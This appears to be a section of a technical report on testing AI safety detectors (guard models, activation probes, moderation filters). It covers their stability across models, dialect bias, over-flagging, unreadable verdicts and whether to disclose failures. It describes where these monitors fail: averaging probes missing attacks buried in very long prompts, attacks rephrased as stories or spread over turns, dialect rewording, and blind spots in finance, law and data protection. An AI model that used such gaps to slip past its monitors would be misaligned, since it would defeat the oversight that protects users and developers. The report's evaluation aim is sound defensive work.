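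The guards' stability ranking also depended on whether they screened inputs or outputs. Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs, while the smaller gpt-oss model fell from second most stable on inputs to least stable on outputs. A developer who tests a guard only on inputs therefore can't assume it will be equally stable on outputs.

An application can avoid the problem by giving the guard only the user's query, but the guard then can't detect malicious instructions hidden in the documents. The release should specify exactly what text the guard received in testing.

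### The two models that make up the substrate

Substrate performance is how well a detector works with a particular pairing of watched model and the model the detector runs on. The substrate includes each model's version and numerical precision, meaning how many bits are used for each number. Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, which can change borderline verdicts.

A laboratory that replaces its blood analyser faces a similar problem. The new machine may give slightly different readings for the same sample, so a cut-off that suited the old one may misclassify patients. The laboratory therefore runs a set of samples on both machines before it relies on the new one.

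Replacing a text guard's own model is like replacing a laboratory's analyser. Replacing the model it watches is more like receiving samples from a different clinic. The analyser is the same, but the samples may be unlike those used to set the cut-off. Replacing the model that a probe watches is like changing both the analyser and the clinic, because the probe takes its readings from inside that model.

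Suppose a model represents a harmful message as the activations (3, 0), and a simple probe's weights are (1, 0). The probe's score is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3. Another model might represent the same message equally clearly as (0, 3), but the same probe would give it a score of 0. Models trained separately won't necessarily store the same information in the same activations, and they may not even have the same number of activations.

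A probe won't run on a watched model with a different number of activations from the one it was trained on, so the developer will notice the problem. An update to the same watched model is more dangerous because the old probe still runs and returns plausible scores, even though the update may have moved the information the probe relies on. Developers should retrain the probe, or at least retest it, after every update.

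A text guard can move between watched models without retraining because it reads ordinary text. But models differ in how often they refuse, how long their answers are and how they phrase them. *Guarding the Meaning (2025)* treats a guard's sensitivity to phrasing as a separate problem from deliberate attacks. A guard with this sensitivity could give different verdicts on two models' answers that mean the same thing.

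### Guard models and the model that wrote the response

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on twelve public datasets. The guards and the models they watched are now old, but the study is still useful because it breaks down the results by the model that wrote each response.

Overall, the guards were overconfident. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so it classified these prompts well even though its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

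Liu and colleagues then split responses to jailbreak attacks by the model that wrote them, keeping ten models with enough responses.

| Guard | Source of training responses | F1 across ten models | ECE across ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Guard Defensive | Mistral | 31.2–89.3% | 22.2–40.8% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | Mistral | 33.3–83.3% | 17.4–36.3% |
| MD-Judge | Not stated | 55.6–92.6% | 14.4–26.2% |
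| Llama Guard 3 | Llama | 60.0–91.2% | 17.1–36.5% |
| Llama Guard | Llama | 44.4–74.6% | 10.5–49.4% |
| HarmBench (Llama) | Several models | 70.6–100% | 6.4–26.7% |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | Several models | 80.0–100% | 3.0–30.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama | 70.0–88.9% | 5.8–39.4% |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0–94.5% | 9.2–37.3% |

Every guard's F1 varied by more than 14 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards generalise less well when trained on one model's responses than on several models' responses. The Aegis guards and WildGuard fit this explanation, but Llama Guard 2 doesn't, since its F1 was about as steady as that of the HarmBench classifiers. The original Llama Guard also fits poorly, because it was trained on Llama responses, yet its F1 was lowest on responses from Llama 2. The HarmBench classifiers may also have had an advantage, because their developers had used these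 responses as a validation set.

Differences in prevalence could explain much of the variation in F1. A watched model that refuses more attacks produces fewer harmful responses, which lowers a guard's F1 even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. With detector A's error rates, F1 would be 92% if half the responses were harmful and 77% if a tenth were. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2. All nine F1 scores on Llama 2 are simple fractions, such as 4/9 and 5/7, which suggests that this subset contained very few harmful responses.

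Liu and colleagues also replaced responses with a single space, which can't be harmful, and had three versions of Llama Guard classify them. The guards gave "safe" an average probability of about 63% when the prompt was safe but only 16% to 29% when it was unsafe. A guard that relies this heavily on the prompt will tend to flag refusals of dangerous requests. It would therefore raise more false alarms on a cautious watched model than on a compliant one.

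Researchers would need to report recall and the false positive rate for each watched model to separate these explanations. The expected calibration error (ECE) figures are harder to attribute to prevalence alone, and no simple correction removed the miscalibration. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, but never by more than 3.3 points.

A later study by She et al. used responses from eight language models and found that how often added documents changed the guards' verdicts depended on which model had written the response.

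### The model a guard runs on

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows how much a detector's performance can depend on the model it uses. Hu gave several general-purpose language models the same moderation prompt and the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful.

| Model running the prompt | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
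| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

A company that moved this prompt from OLMo to Llama would go from missing half of the harmful items to blocking most of the harmless ones. R1-Distill-Llama is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in reasoning, so even a new version of the same model can behave very differently. The error rates barely changed when Hu repeated the tests with three random seeds, so random variation doesn't explain the contrast between models.

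These models are small, and some of the gap may come from using the same default threshold for all of them. Setting a separate threshold for each would probably bring their error rates closer together. Purpose-built guards raised fewer false alarms on the same items and were better calibrated, but several missed more of the harmful items outside the categories their documentation covers.

Hu also tested a larger Qwen model but left it out of the main ranking, partly because it ran at full 16-bit precision on three benchmarks and in compressed form on the other four. This was the right decision, because a reader could not tell whether a difference between benchmarks came from the items or from the compression. Many releases treat precision as a minor technical detail. Hu also reports a small preprocessing difference for Gemma, which has no separate place for system instructions, so they went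 into the user's message.

### Probes and long inputs

A probe can fail even if the watched model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes mostly on short prompts, because training on very long ones is expensive. They tested the probes on long prompts that combined a request with code from several repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

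| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
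| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages token scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack each score 10, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. The average is 1.2 in a 500-token prompt, so the probe catches the attack, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses it. The attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but in such a long prompt the harmless tokens still outweigh the attack.

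The MultiMax probe uses several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each head anywhere in the prompt, so extra text can't dilute an attack. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores highly. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and such errors were independent, about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would contain at least one.

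The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages, so one odd token has less effect. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further tests. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training it on short ones.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. With that many attacks, the rolling-window probe's 3.0% miss rate would be seven misses, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%, still far below the linear probe's 99%. The rolling-window probe did worse on other changes in the input, missing 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

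Pairing a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request, but Flash then receives only the requests for which the probe's score is uncertain. If a probe gives a long attack a confidently low score, as an averaging probe would, the attack never reaches Flash. The choice of second stage also matters, because Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks even though it reads text rather than activations. Developers should therefore test each stage and the combination on inputs as long as those their users will send.

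### Dialects and languages

A detector's users also differ in how they write. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited filters that check prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless prompts from Standard American English into five other varieties of English. They ran three text filters on every version: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API.

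Each cell gives the recall, followed by the false positive rate.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% / 15.6% | 37.3% / 3.8% | 30.0% / 0.2% |
| African American Vernacular | 88.1% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 8.1% | 26.9% / 0.1% |
| Chicano | 76.1% / 43.8% | 45.2% / 2.8% | 28.2% / 0.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.1% / 21.3% | 41.9% / 8.6% | 28.5% / 0.3% |
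| Indian | 69.4% / 15.7% | 34.6% / 1.3% | 29.8% / 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% / 8.0% | 41.7% / 6.5% | 25.4% / 0.2% |

The filters failed in different ways. NSFW-T wrongly flagged nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in Standard English. OpenAI's filter raised almost no false alarms in any variety but caught fewer toxic prompts in Jamaican and African American English. LatentGuard's problem was that its false positive rate doubled on African American English. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging toxic prompts in dialect, which is confusing because flagging more toxic prompts is an improvement.

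#### The typo control

A filter might react to any unusual text, not just dialect. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the Standard English prompts. They adjusted the number of typos until each misspelled prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was, as measured by a separate model, CLIP. If the filter reacted only to how unusual the text was, the typos would have about the same effect as the dialect.

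General trouble with unfamiliar text clearly does not explain why NSFW-T's false positive rate rose by 28 points on Chicano English, since typos, the control, changed that rate by less than half a point in every comparison. For the other two filters, it explains a large part of the difference. Typos alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of recall that OpenAI's filter lost on Jamaican English, and for 3.1 of the 4.3 points by which LatentGuard's false positive rate rose on African American English.

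The study's main weakness is its dialect prompts, which a language model wrote and no native speakers checked. Kim and colleagues had another model translate them back into Standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning. But the harmless Chicano English prompts had an average CLIP similarity of only 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two different Standard English prompts of the same kind. CLIP may handle dialect badly, or the rewriting may have changed more than the dialect, so the largest effect in the audit depends on the least certain translations.

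#### Retraining and other languages

Kim and colleagues also trained their own classifier, using the same design as NSFW-T. When all the training prompts were in Standard English, its average accuracy was 95%, but its accuracy in the worst group (each group combines one variety with one label) was 68%. When the same number of training prompts was divided equally among the six varieties, worst-group accuracy was 99.95%. Training on a set with only 1% dialect prompts reduced the average gap in false positive rates from 11.5 percentage points to 0.1.

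This result is encouraging because adding 1% of dialect prompts takes little work, but it probably overstates the benefit in real use. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. The toxic and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell the collections apart.

Kim and colleagues tested only OpenAI's filter in languages other than English. Its recall was 31.9% in Standard German and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic, close to its 30.0% in Standard English, but fell to 24.1% in Bavarian and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. A filter's performance in a standard language therefore may not hold in its regional varieties. Developers who report English and other languages separately, as Meta does for Llama Guard 4, could still miss such drops.

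The watched model may also treat dialect differently. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open chat models 2,219 text-completion prompts based on Wikipedia. The researchers either stated the user's identity in standard English, as in "I'm Black Male", or wrote the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. Stating that the user was Black raised the refusal rate, while writing in dialect reduced refusals to almost zero.

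Haq and Saldías's term for this, "dialect jailbreak", is too strong because completing a sentence from Wikipedia is not dangerous help. They also used one fixed instruction for each dialect, so the instruction's wording may have caused some of the effect. The study tested chat models, not guards, but it is relevant to both. If a watched model refuses less often when users write in dialect, its output guard will judge a different mix of responses for those users. Developers who test fairness only by adding statements of identity to prompts also leave dialect untested.

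### Why each group needs both error rates

NSFW-T has its highest recall for speakers of African American English, but its false positive rate shows that it also blocks twice as many of their harmless prompts. OpenAI's filter has almost the same false positive rate for every group, so a reader who saw only that figure would miss the drop in recall.

An overall rate can hide either problem. Suppose a tenth of the 9,900 harmless messages that detector A screens are in a dialect. Its overall false positive rate of 5% could combine a rate of 4% on the standard messages with 14% on the dialect ones. Dialect speakers would then receive 28% of the false alarms while sending 10% of the harmless messages.

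F1 and accuracy are poor substitutes for the two rates, especially if the test set contains different proportions of harmful messages for each group.

Developers who try to close a gap should publish both rates for every group before and after the change, since the gap may shrink only because the detector has become worse for the group it used to serve well. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) reports this effect for a method that sets a separate threshold for each group, tested on models that predict outcomes such as income from US census data. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both across the whole population and in the worst-off group, so it reduced inequality mostly by making the predictions worse for everyone.

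### When nobody knows who the users are

Developers can reasonably object that they don't know their users' ethnicity, age or first language, and that collecting this information would invade people's privacy. Even if they had it, some groups would be too small to test.

The second problem, small subgroup samples, mostly affects recall. If detector A's test set has 990 harmless dialect messages and a false positive rate of 14% on them, the 95% interval is about 12% to 16%. But if only ten of its 100 harmful messages are in the dialect, catching nine gives a recall of 90% with an interval from 60% to 98%. A developer would need about 200 harmful messages from each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% recall in one and 80% in the other.

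Developers can detect a gap between Standard English and a dialect with fewer messages if they test each message in both versions, as Kim and colleagues did. Suppose detector A flags 90 of 100 harmful messages in Standard English and 83 of 100 in dialect. If the two sets contained unrelated messages, the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). If they contained two versions of the same messages, with eight flagged only in Standard English and one only in dialect, chance would be a less likely explanation (p ≈ 0.04). This method also needs no information about users, but it does need speakers of the dialect to write or check the messages. Kim and colleagues' audit had no such speakers.

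Small groups also make the worst result look worse than it is. If a developer tests twelve groups, each with 100 harmful messages, and the true recall is 90% in all of them, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 85%. A reported shortfall for the "worst-served group" could therefore be due to chance alone.

Tomar recommends publishing a baseline that shows how much the results change when the audit is repeated. In the census study, hiding some people's race and sex changed which fairness method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete data and a new random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%. Without that baseline, the 37.3% would seem like a serious effect of missing data. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the new seed also changed which people were in the sample. Tomar kept everyone's true race and sex for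 measuring the results, so the study doesn't show how to calculate error rates for groups that nobody has identified.

Developers can report both error rates by language, input length, watched model and whether the prompt includes retrieved documents without collecting demographic data, since the system's own records contain all of these. For dialects, they can publish paired tests. For age or ethnicity, they could recruit volunteers who agree to share that information, while acknowledging that volunteers may not write like other users. Each figure should come with an interval and the number of harmful and harmless cases. If a group is too small for a useful estimate, developers should say in the release that they did not adequately test it, because readers could otherwise assume that the overall figure applies.

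### When to test again

Collins and colleagues write that "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A test supports a model only under the conditions tested. Authors who follow TRIPOD+AI report any update that resulted from an evaluation and how the model performed afterwards (items 12f and 24). The items don't specify which changes should prompt a new test. For detectors, the need for a new test depends on what changed and on what the detector takes as input.

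| Change | Probe | Text guard |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the watched model | Retrain if necessary, reset the threshold and repeat all tests | Test an output guard on the new model's responses; check whether the traffic to an input guard has changed |
| New model or version running the detector | Does not apply separately, since the probe reads the watched model | Repeat all tests and reset the threshold |
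| New numerical precision or serving software | Compare scores and verdicts on saved messages | Compare scores and verdicts on saved messages |
| Longer inputs, retrieved documents or a new language | Test on the new kind of input | Test on the new kind of input |

When a developer compares a detector's verdicts on saved messages, most of the messages need no new labels. The developer runs the old and new versions of the detector on the same messages and calculates the share of verdicts that change, which is the flip rate that She et al. use. Only messages whose verdicts changed can alter the detector's counts of right and wrong answers, so annotators need to label only those. If 2% of detector A's 10,000 verdicts changed, annotators would need to label 200 messages.

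Recall can fall seriously even when the overall flip rate is low. If an update made detector A miss 20 of the 90 harmful messages it used to catch, only 0.2% of its verdicts would change, but its recall would fall from 90% to 70%. Developers should therefore set separate flip-rate limits for harmful and harmless messages before running the comparison.

When the watched model changes, the old labels for an output guard no longer apply, because the new model answers differently. Annotators have to label a fresh sample of responses. The developer can still reuse the prompts to compare how the guard handles the two models' answers to the same requests.

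The provider of a hosted detector can replace the model behind the same web address without customers knowing. Providers should give each version a fixed name, announce changes in advance and keep the old version available long enough for customers to run both on their own traffic.

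## Known kinds of failure and how much to publish about them

An update can make a detector much worse on one kind of message while barely changing its overall error rates. A failure class is a set of inputs that people can describe in advance and on which a detector's error rate is much higher than its average. For example, Detector A flags 32% of harmless messages that look harmful, but only 2% of other harmless messages. In another example, the averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts.

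A buyer learns much less from a single mistake than from a class of failures. If detector A blocks one question about paracetamol, nobody can tell from that whether it would block the next. Failure classes also differ from subgroups of users because they depend on the text rather than on who wrote it, although dialects fit both descriptions.

General disclaimers are too vague to act on. Pham and colleagues warn that guards produce both false positives and false negatives, and that UniGuard "should not be treated as a complete safety solution", especially in fields such as healthcare, law and finance. That is sensible advice, but a hospital can't tell from it how often UniGuard would block nurses' questions or miss dangerous ones. A useful entry for a class of failure describes the inputs and gives the error rate on them, the number of test cases and the overall error rate for comparison.

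Neither STARD-AI nor TRIPOD+AI requires developers to look for classes of failure. Item 23 of the STARD-AI checklist covers "any" error analysis, so developers who never examined their detector's mistakes have nothing to report. Item 33 covers limitations, but a general disclaimer could satisfy it. TRIPOD+AI comes closer because it covers performance in key subgroups, though in medicine these are usually groups of patients. Both lists also cover intended use, which matters because a developer can respond to a failure class by ruling out the uses it affects while keeping others, as when a guard that blocks most questions about drugs may still suit a bank.

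Developers who search a detector's errors for patterns will nearly always find some, especially when there are as few errors as detector A's ten misses. STARD-AI (item 21) asks authors to say which analyses of how accuracy varies they planned and which were exploratory. If developers found a failure class through exploratory analysis, they should measure its error rate again on new cases.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

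XSTest, a widely used test of over-flagging, has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A guard might flag a safe question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for instance, because of the word "kill".

Some new guards do well on it. Arbiter, the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flags 12 of the 250 safe prompts, a false positive rate of 4.8%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a rate of 4.0% as an improvement, but the difference is only two prompts. Arbiter's true rate on prompts like these could be from about 3% to 8%.

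Guards do far worse on other test sets. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested several guards on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and on the thousand hardest prompts from OR-Bench, a similar collection.

| Guard | F1 on English prompts | PHTest prompts flagged | OR-Bench hard prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
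| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.9% | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | 88.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 88.1% | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86.3% | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The guard with the highest F1 flags more than four in five of the hard prompts, which a buyer who compared F1 alone would not see. Manohararajah and Thangarasa developed Polyglot-DC2-Guard themselves, so its low rates need an independent check. The OR-Bench figures overstate what ordinary users would experience, because the set contains only the hardest prompts.

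A test on easy prompts would not reveal this failure either. In *BELLS-O*, an independent comparison of 33 detectors, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 300 clearly harmless prompts, and it flagged none. They calculate that the true rate at which it flags such prompts could still be up to 1.3%. The smaller versions flagged 73% and 82% of the hard prompts, although the difference in size may explain some of the gap.

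Lek and colleagues tested whether classifiers raise more false alarms when a prompt contains more trigger words, meaning words typical of prompt injections. They used NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing such words, and split the results by the number of trigger words. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%. The percentages imply about 113 prompts in each group, so false alarms rose from two to 12 for Granite and from none to three for Llama Guard 4. Chance is unlikely to explain Granite's increase but could easily explain Llama Guard 4's.

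A threshold chosen on plain text can fail in the same way. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), monitors with thresholds set to flag about 1% of plain harmless prompts flagged 30% to 40% of harmless prompts with unusual wording. One probe caught 72% of a set of harmful prompts that the monitored model had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the unusually worded harmless prompts. An alert on such text therefore only about doubles the odds that it is harmful.

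### Verdicts that change with the wording

A guard that relies on surface wording may give different verdicts on sentences that mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* gives the example of a guard that scored two polite refusals differently. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a safety score of 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

For the main test, the researchers used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer prompts from a hate-speech dataset and reword each answer several times. The same model then discarded rewordings it classified as changing the meaning. Six guards scored every version, and the researchers counted an answer as "flipped" if at least one rewording reversed the guard's verdict.

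Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts. Borderline verdicts flipped 24% to 83% of the time, but that is less worrying because a small change in the score can reverse them.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers were in the confidently unsafe group. The measure also rises with the number of rewordings. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 5% chance of reversing the verdict, about 40% of answers would flip at least once.

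Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning. When the researchers checked the filtering model against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close matches. Keeping only its most confident decisions raised this to 92%, but the model then found only 6.5% of the true matches. In one published pair, a formal sentence about people being required to return to their "national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country." The guard's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, which may be correct because the new sentence is more hostile.

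Training the guards to score all versions alike reduced flips and slightly raised average accuracy, but it did not work equally well on new styles such as legal language and pirate talk. For three of the six guards, confidently safe answers flipped more often after the training. The guards are now old, so developers would need to repeat the test on current ones and have people check a sample of the rewordings.

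If a guard takes its policy at run time, the wording of the policy matters too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the agent traces fixed and reworded the policy that language models used to judge them. Three annotators confirmed that each rewording kept the same rules, exceptions and burden of proof. The researchers also ran identical prompts three times, because some verdicts change between identical runs.

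Repeating the original prompt changed 6.8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and rewording it changed 7% to 9%, so the wording itself had little effect. Some other models were more sensitive. Beyond the variation between identical runs, rearranging the policy's sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, and moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond that variation. Weng and colleagues still class 31% of its changes as unreasonable because they occurred on clear cases, but these may just be variation between identical runs.

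GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest wording effect of the four smaller models under the first policy but the largest under the second. Buyers who write their own policy should therefore repeat the test with it. They can do this with little effort by writing two or three equivalent versions and comparing the verdicts on a few hundred messages.

### Harms outside the training categories

A guard trained on a fixed list of harms can be weak on harms outside the list and on specialised forms of the listed harms. Kang and colleagues' benchmark pairs rule-breaking examples with safe ones on the same topic, and Llama Guard 4's results on it differ sharply by field.

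| Source of the rules | Recall | F1 | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 75.9% | 83.5% | 93% |
| Social media messaging | 54.8% | 62.1% | 72% |
| Finance | 60.6% | 58.5% | 57% |
| Law | 65.8% | 56.6% | 50% |
| GDPR | 3.4% | 6.0% | about 25% |

The last column follows from the other two:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1)

Comparing a guard with random flagging matters most for law, where Llama Guard 4's recall of 66% might seem acceptable. Its precision was 50%, and if half the examples are harmful, a guard that flagged messages at random would have the same precision. Llama Guard 4 therefore seems to have had almost no ability to tell the unsafe legal examples from the safe ones. This comparison is approximate, because the published figures may be averages over several kinds of harm.

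A newer version of a classifier can be worse at detecting some kinds of content. Recall on the GDPR examples was 60.2% for Llama Guard 2, 24.5% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and 3.4% for Llama Guard 4. Over the same three versions, recall on social media messages rose from 36.3% to 54.8%. A company that updated its guard to catch more of those messages could have lost nearly all its coverage of data protection without noticing.

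Technical vocabulary may be one cause. *ExpGuard* (2026) gives the example of "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, and suggests that a general guard would probably not recognise a deceptive request that uses the word this way. Its test set has 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law, labelled by experts in those fields.

Specialised training helps a guard in its own domain, but it doesn't replace a general guard. *FinGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 82% to 96% on five kinds of financial misconduct, such as money laundering, compared with 76% to 81% for a much larger general model. But on general safety benchmarks, FinGuard scored about 81% on queries, while Qwen3Guard scored 85% to 87%, so a bank might reasonably run both.

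Developers can't rely on language models to find these gaps. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that these models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence.

General guards do not always perform badly on specialised subjects, however. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two small general guards each blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard 3 1B wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, and ShieldGemma 2B only 1.3%. ShieldGemma's result is surprising because it caught none of Kang and colleagues' unsafe examples on finance, law or the GDPR, and under a quarter of the harmful prompts in *BELLS-O*. ShieldGemma applies a policy that its user supplies, so differences in the policy or threshold may explain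 the contrast. Describing a failure class as "medical queries" or "legal queries" is therefore incomplete unless the developer also publishes the policy and threshold used to produce the figure.

### When a detector returns no verdict

Sometimes a detector gives no usable answer. A guard model may return output that the application can't interpret, the request may time out, or the input may exceed the model's limit. The medical equivalents are blurred scans and spoiled blood samples. Under STARD-AI, authors should report how they handled indeterminate results (item 19) and missing data (item 20).

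Suppose a new version of detector A returns no verdict on 20 of the 100 harmful messages and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. It flags 72 of the remaining 80 harmful messages and 485 of the remaining 9,702 harmless ones.

| Treatment of messages without a verdict | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 72 / 80 = 90% | 485 / 9,702 = 5.0% |
| Count them as allowed | 72 / 100 = 72% | 485 / 9,900 = 4.9% |
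| Count them as flagged | 92 / 100 = 92% | 683 / 9,900 = 6.9% |

If the developers drop these messages, the new version looks exactly as good as the old one. But if the customer's application lets a message through whenever the detector fails, 28 harmful messages get through instead of 10. The correct treatment is the one that matches what the application does, which developers may not know. They should therefore publish how many harmful and how many harmless cases got no verdict, so that customers can work out all three rows.

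Waibl and colleagues exclude replies without a verdict and acknowledge that their rates measure how often a system is right when it answers, not how often it answers. When they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a detector, Anthropic's own classifiers sometimes stopped its reply. Excluding those stops instead of counting them as alerts lowered the detector's false positive rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks from 14.4% to 3.5%.

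In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed verdicts for 153 of 735 comparisons between an original and a reworded policy. The effect of rewording was 7.6 percentage points when those comparisons were excluded and 26.6 when each was counted as a changed verdict. Weng and colleagues publish both figures and propose a "Judge Card", a short form that includes the rule for interpreting replies, the number of retries, the model version and the test date.

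Many studies handle missing verdicts in ways that are easy to overlook. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes an evaluation that counted any output without the expected phrase as "not a refusal" and kept no separate record of the failure. *BioFirewall* (2026), on screening for biosecurity risks, counts an unreadable verdict as a failure to flag in one experiment and drops the case in another. Both papers deserve credit for explaining this, because few readers could have worked it out from the results.

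The fault can also be in the tester's software. In tests for *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), the software read a guard's verdict from the first token of its output, but the guard always began with two line breaks. The measured block rate was therefore zero, although the guard blocks almost everything. The researchers now check that nearly all the probability at that position belongs to the two verdict words, and treat anything else as a formatting failure.

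Missing verdicts do not always change the conclusion. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) repeated its main analysis with unreadable verdicts handled in three ways. The average effect was 11.5 percentage points when they were excluded or counted as safe, and 13.7 when they were counted as harmful. This check needs no new data, so developers have little reason to omit it.

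### People who read the results

The main limit of the comparison with medicine is that someone who wants to misuse an AI model may read the paper about its detector and use it to avoid detection. Fixed test sets overstate how well a detector performs against people who adapt to it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a study in which an adapting attacker got past twelve recent defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

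Publishing a detector's failure rates can therefore make its overall recall figure out of date. Detector A catches 69 of the 70 clear harmful messages in its test set and 21 of the 30 hard ones, for an overall recall of 90%. Suppose its developers publish these rates, and misusers respond by sending more hard messages, until these make up 80% of all harmful messages. The detector still catches the same share of each kind, but its overall recall falls to 76%.

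### The argument over disclosure

Publishing failure classes helps the people who deploy detectors. A hospital that knows its detector flags many harmless questions about doses can send those alerts to a pharmacist. A bank that knows its detector misses most data protection violations can add a second one. Neither can do this if it knows only the overall error rates. They need a description of each failure class and its error rate, but they usually don't need the prompts that the detector got wrong.

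Published failures can also help people who want to misuse a model, but some help them much more than others. Knowing that a classifier blocks harmless questions about history barely helps anyone cause harm, so developers have no security reason to hide false alarms. Knowing which harmful requests it misses is more useful, but keeping this secret protects little if anyone can download the classifier and test it in private. Secrecy protects more if the classifier runs only on the provider's servers, where the provider can notice repeated attempts and block the account.

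Supporters of disclosure also argue that hidden failures go unfixed. Customers can't press for repairs to a fault they don't know about, and developers may not know about it either, though some developers surely repair faults without announcing them. The fall in Llama Guard's recall on GDPR examples became known because outsiders ran the test and published the results by field. This plausibly supports the argument, but it doesn't show that publication leads to faster repairs.

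These claims conflict mainly over classes of severe harm that a hosted detector misses, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Even a narrow description of such a class could show a misuser where to concentrate. False alarms and misses of minor harms can be published with examples.

| Option | What customers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish rates by class without examples | Where they need another safeguard | Outsiders can't check the labels |
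| Share details with vetted evaluators | Whether someone independent confirmed the rates | Someone must choose the evaluators, and details may leak |
| Delay publication | Everything, but late | They use a faulty detector in the meantime |

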